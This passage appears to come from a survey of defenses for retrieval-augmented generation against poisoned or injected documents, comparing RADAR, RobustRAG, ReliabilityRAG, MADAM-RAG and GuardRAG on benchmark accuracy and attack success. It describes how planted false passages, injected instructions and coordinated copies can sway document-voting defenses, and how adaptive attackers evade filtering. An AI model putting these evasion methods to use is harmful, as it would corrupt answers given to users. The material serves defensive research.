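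This requirement would also delay some true updates. Apple's change of chief executive appeared on the company's website and in many newspapers, so a system could verify it quickly. The appointment of a new head teacher at a village school might appear only on a local blog. If the system accepts nothing without strong evidence of origin, it will keep giving the old name. If it makes an exception for obscure subjects, attackers can use that exception. It could instead report the new name with its source and say that it has found no independent confirmation.

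## Revising earlier answers as evidence arrives

A system that answers the same question repeatedly can compare new text with its last answer instead of what the model learned in training. The last answer came from retrieved documents, so it can be more recent than the model's knowledge cutoff, and the system can drop it when the documents change. RADAR, the defense that Chen and colleagues compared with Astute RAG on news questions, works this way.

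### How RADAR selects documents

RADAR would handle the ten passages in the Apple example as follows:

1. The language model answers the question from each document alone, with an instruction to add no outside knowledge. RADAR discards documents that give no useful answer, which leaves two answers for Ternus and three for Cook.
2. A second model, trained to judge whether one statement supports or contradicts another, compares every pair of answers. It gives documents *i* and *j* an agreement score *M*ᵢⱼ and a contradiction score *C*ᵢⱼ, both between 0 and 1.
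3. Each document gets a centrality score *v*ᵢ, which is high if it agrees with documents that themselves agree with many others.
4. RADAR calculates a cost for dropping each document and a cost for keeping it. The cost of dropping is *S*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ*e*^(−*i*/*k*), where *i* is the document's search rank and *k* the number retrieved. The cost of keeping, *F*ᵢ, is its average contradiction with the other documents, weighted by their centrality.
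5. It chooses the set of documents with the lowest total cost, adding *M*ᵢⱼ whenever it keeps one document of a pair and drops the other.
6. It removes any remaining answer that differs too much in meaning from the rest, and the language model writes the final answer.

Step 5 selects documents with a graph cut. The documents are points linked to each other and to two end points, "keep" and "drop", and each link has a weight. The best selection comes from separating the two end points by cutting links with the smallest possible total weight, and a standard algorithm finds this cut exactly.

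If the answers form two groups, with full agreement within each group and full contradiction between them, these formulas reduce to a majority vote. The three Cook articles outnumber the two reports about Ternus, so RADAR drops the Ternus reports. A prior check would make the same mistake, but here the model's memory played no part in it.

### Belief in the old answer

When the question comes up again, RADAR adds the last answer to the graph as a memory node. Let *π* be the average agreement between that answer and the documents from the previous round, and *L* its average agreement with the new documents. The updated belief in the old answer, which becomes the cost of dropping it, is

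*πL* / [*πL* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *L*)].

A matching formula uses contradiction scores to calculate the loss from keeping the earlier answer. If the belief starts at *π* = 0.8, average support of 0.2 lowers it to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.5, and average support of 0.1 lowers it to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. Average support of 0.5 leaves the belief unchanged, and higher support raises it.

The formula uses an average, so two documents that both support the old answer count as much as fifty that do. RADAR also calculates the next *π* from how well the new answer agrees with the current documents, without carrying the updated belief forward, so an answer that has held up for ten rounds has no more weight than one that held up equally well in the last round alone.

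Chen and colleagues assume that if the old answer is wrong, the probability of seeing support for it is 1 − *L*, because true documents will contradict a wrong answer or fail to support it. But after the correct answer changes, old articles stay online and still support the old one.

### Why a true change may take time to win

The likely result is a delay, though this is an inference from the method, and Chen and colleagues did not measure it. Suppose the last answer was Cook, with *π* = 0.8, and ten new documents each name either Cook or Ternus.

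| Documents naming Ternus | Average support for Cook | Belief in Cook |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.31 |

When two early reports correctly name Ternus, the system's belief in Cook still rises, because the other eight documents name Cook. The outcome also depends on the graph's links between the memory node and the documents that agree with it. With perfect agreement and contradiction scores, RADAR would switch to Ternus once six of the ten documents named him, even though belief in Cook would still be 0.73. The delay would therefore depend on how soon new pages outnumber old ones in the search results. That might take days for Apple but years for a village school.

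The delay also protects the system against forged reports. When one early report names a new chief executive and nine older pages contradict it, the graph is the same whether the report is true or forged, so the system can't tell which it is from agreement alone. If an attacker gets a false answer accepted in one round, that answer becomes the system's memory in the next.

Chen and colleagues report a failure that involved both sparse evidence and an attack. The question was who won the FIFA Men's World Cup, and the expected answers were Barcelona for 2015 and Real Madrid for 2016. These clubs won the Club World Cup, so the question seems to be misworded, which may be why the search found so little. Only one page retrieved for 2016 was informative. When the researchers placed a poisoned document above it, RADAR filtered out the correct page and the memory node kept an outdated answer.

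### Tests on changing answers

Chen and colleagues built a set of 500 questions with answers for several years, such as who was president of the United States in 2015 and in 2018. For each year they retrieved the top 50 web pages, and they had DeepSeek write a false answer and a false passage. The answer never changed for 22.2% of the questions, changed once for 26.2% and changed more often for the rest. The answer changed between one year in the set and the next 68.3% of the time.

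The other methods received a history in two ways. In the first, each method received every document retrieved so far, newest first. With DeepSeek and no attack, RADAR scored 74.02% and undefended retrieval scored 70.76%. Astute RAG and InstructRAG scored 73.48% and 73.41%, too close to RADAR's score to tell which method is better.

In the second, each method received only the new documents and its previous answer. The table shows accuracy without an attack and with an injected instruction in one of the 50 documents.

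| Method | No attack | Injection ranked 1st | Injection ranked 25th | Injection ranked 50th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70.70% | 37.68% | 36.98% | 14.84% |
| Astute RAG | 64.17% | 60.08% | 64.68% | 62.06% |
| InstructRAG | 83.10% | 57.38% | 55.34% | 42.22% |
| RADAR | 74.02% | 63.60% | 70.12% | 70.05% |

InstructRAG was nine points more accurate than RADAR without an attack, but its accuracy fell by 26 to 41 points under attack, while RADAR's fell by 4 to 10. The injection succeeded on 25% to 49% of questions against InstructRAG and on 6% to 18% against RADAR. InstructRAG's result for the 25th rank needs checking, because the same two figures (55.34% accuracy and 25.46% attack success) also appear in the other setup, for planted false passages at that rank.

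On these figures, RADAR would have the higher overall accuracy only if attackers targeted more than about 25% of questions with the injection ranked last, or 59% with it ranked first. Results were similar for planted false passages, with InstructRAG scoring 53% to 56% and RADAR 64% to 70%, though Chen and colleagues tested these passages only with the full document history.

Which method scores higher also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, InstructRAG scored 72.68% without an attack, compared with 61.29% for RADAR, but RADAR led by less than a point when the injection came first. With Grok-4-fast, RADAR led even without an attack, by 56.68% to 46.83%.

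RADAR without its memory node scored only 54.13% with DeepSeek, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mainly from the dynamic design. The memory node may not account for all of the improvement, because the previous year's answer was usually wrong by the next year. In the version with memory, the model also writes its final answer from the short answers alone and is told not to correct them even if they seem outdated. The questions contain no year, and DeepSeek, a model from late 2024, has probably learned later answers to many of them. The instruction could raise accuracy just by stopping the model from giving those later answers.

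### What the tests leave out about delay

These tests don't measure how soon a system adopts a true change. The snapshots are at least a year apart, so by the next one the web has had months to reflect the change, and the tests can't detect a delay of days or weeks. The accuracy figures also pool all the snapshots, so they don't separate the first snapshot after a change, when a memory of the old answer could do harm, from years in which nothing changed.

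A direct test would repeat the search daily after a known change and record when the system switched answers. For comparison, it would also need forged changes backed by the same number of documents. It would have to include questions that users ask for the first time, for which RADAR has no memory and selects among the current documents.

### Agreement between documents without a prior

Other defenses compare documents only with each other and keep no earlier answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which splits the passages into small groups and has the model answer from each group separately. In one version, it counts the keywords in these answers and gives the model only the frequent ones to write a final answer. A planted passage can affect only its own group, so the researchers can prove for some questions that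 no text an attacker writes would spoil the answer. They proved this for 38% of the questions on RealTimeQA, where accuracy without an attack was 71%.

The guarantee covers a limited number of planted passages, and Xiang and colleagues mainly allowed one in ten passages in their experiments. They say the problem is solvable only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. They treat the model's prior as missing or unreliable, because otherwise retrieval would be unnecessary. They also avoid relying on search rank or timestamps, because an attacker can manipulate them.

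Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view of rank in *ReliabilityRAG*. They argue that search engines have spent two decades making high positions hard to fake. Their method gets an answer from each document, marks every pair of answers that contradict each other, and keeps the largest set of documents without a contradiction. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. If three pages supported Cook and three supported Ternus, the method would keep the set containing the top-ranked page.

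Revising answers this way lowers accuracy only slightly when nobody is attacking. With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, Shen and colleagues measured 76% accuracy on RealTimeQA, compared with 77% for undefended retrieval and 60% for Astute RAG. When the top document contained an injected instruction, the method scored 70%, undefended retrieval 49% and Astute RAG 45%. Astute RAG's loss without an attack again depended on the model, and with a small Llama model it scored two points above undefended retrieval.

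Shen and colleagues also prove that if at most a fifth of the documents are corrupted and the contradiction test makes few enough errors, the chance of selecting a corrupted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With a perfect contradiction test, the corrupted share can be anything below half. But the proof treats a contradiction between two uncorrupted documents as a rare error. Just after Apple changed its chief executive, uncorrupted old and new pages contradicted each other, so the guarantee wouldn't cover the period when an update is most at risk.

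Checking retrieved documents against each other still has an advantage over checking them against what the model learned in training. Once enough pages name Ternus, a vote among the documents goes to him, however high a probability the model assigns to Cook.

A different design, MADAM-RAG, is meant to protect answers that only a few documents support. Wang and colleagues developed it along with the RAMDocs questions. A separate copy of the model answers from each document, the copies debate for up to three rounds, and another model call combines their answers. The researchers tested questions with two correct answers, keeping one supporting document for the first answer while increasing the number for the second from one to three. Accuracy with ordinary retrieval fell by up to 8 points as the imbalance grew, and MADAM-RAG's fell less. MADAM-RAG might therefore report both Cook and Ternus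 while the evidence is mixed, but Wang and colleagues didn't test updates, and its accuracy still fell as they added false documents.

### Copies and coordinated planting

Every method that counts agreeing documents depends on those documents being independent, but search results often aren't. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, that had passed an automatic check for correctness. Of these, 33.2% cited several web addresses that traced back to a single original source.

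Copied articles can tip the vote toward either the new answer or the old one. If six sites reprint one agency report about Ternus, the update immediately outvotes three older articles, although only one newsroom has confirmed it. A forged report reprinted by six sites wins just as easily. If the sites have instead reprinted an old profile of Cook, the copies delay the correction.

An attacker can also create the agreement directly by planting documents. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested ReliabilityRAG with GPT-4o on HotpotQA, using ten documents per question. Increasing the number of planted documents from three to five raised the attack success rate from 16% to 46%. With five, the rate was lower for undefended retrieval, at 30%, probably because the planted documents had become the largest consistent set, so the defense removed the genuine text that would have competed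 with them.

GuardRAG instead treats close agreement as a warning sign. It removes near-duplicates, groups the remaining documents by similarity and deletes the most suspicious group of three or more. Groups rank as more suspicious when they are larger, more tightly packed and closer to the question. In the same test with five planted documents, this held the attack success rate to 8%.

GuardRAG can delete honest documents when they agree with each other. Jiao and colleagues added copies of correct passages to unattacked search results, and accuracy stayed at 90% because GuardRAG's first step removed the copies. When they added paraphrases instead, accuracy fell to 72% and GuardRAG deleted 35.6% of the honest documents. Like TrustRAG's filter, it could mistake a well-reported change of chief executive for an attack. Jiao and colleagues say that telling malicious coordination from legitimate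 agreement remains an open problem.

Tracing documents to their original source would reduce errors from copying. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to grade how well an answer uses its sources, including whether they are independent, and it graded 83.9% of their test cases correctly. Tracing is less useful against an attacker who writes each planted page separately. When Jiao and colleagues let an attacker use feedback from the defense to choose passages that were less alike, the attack success rate against GuardRAG rose to 23%.
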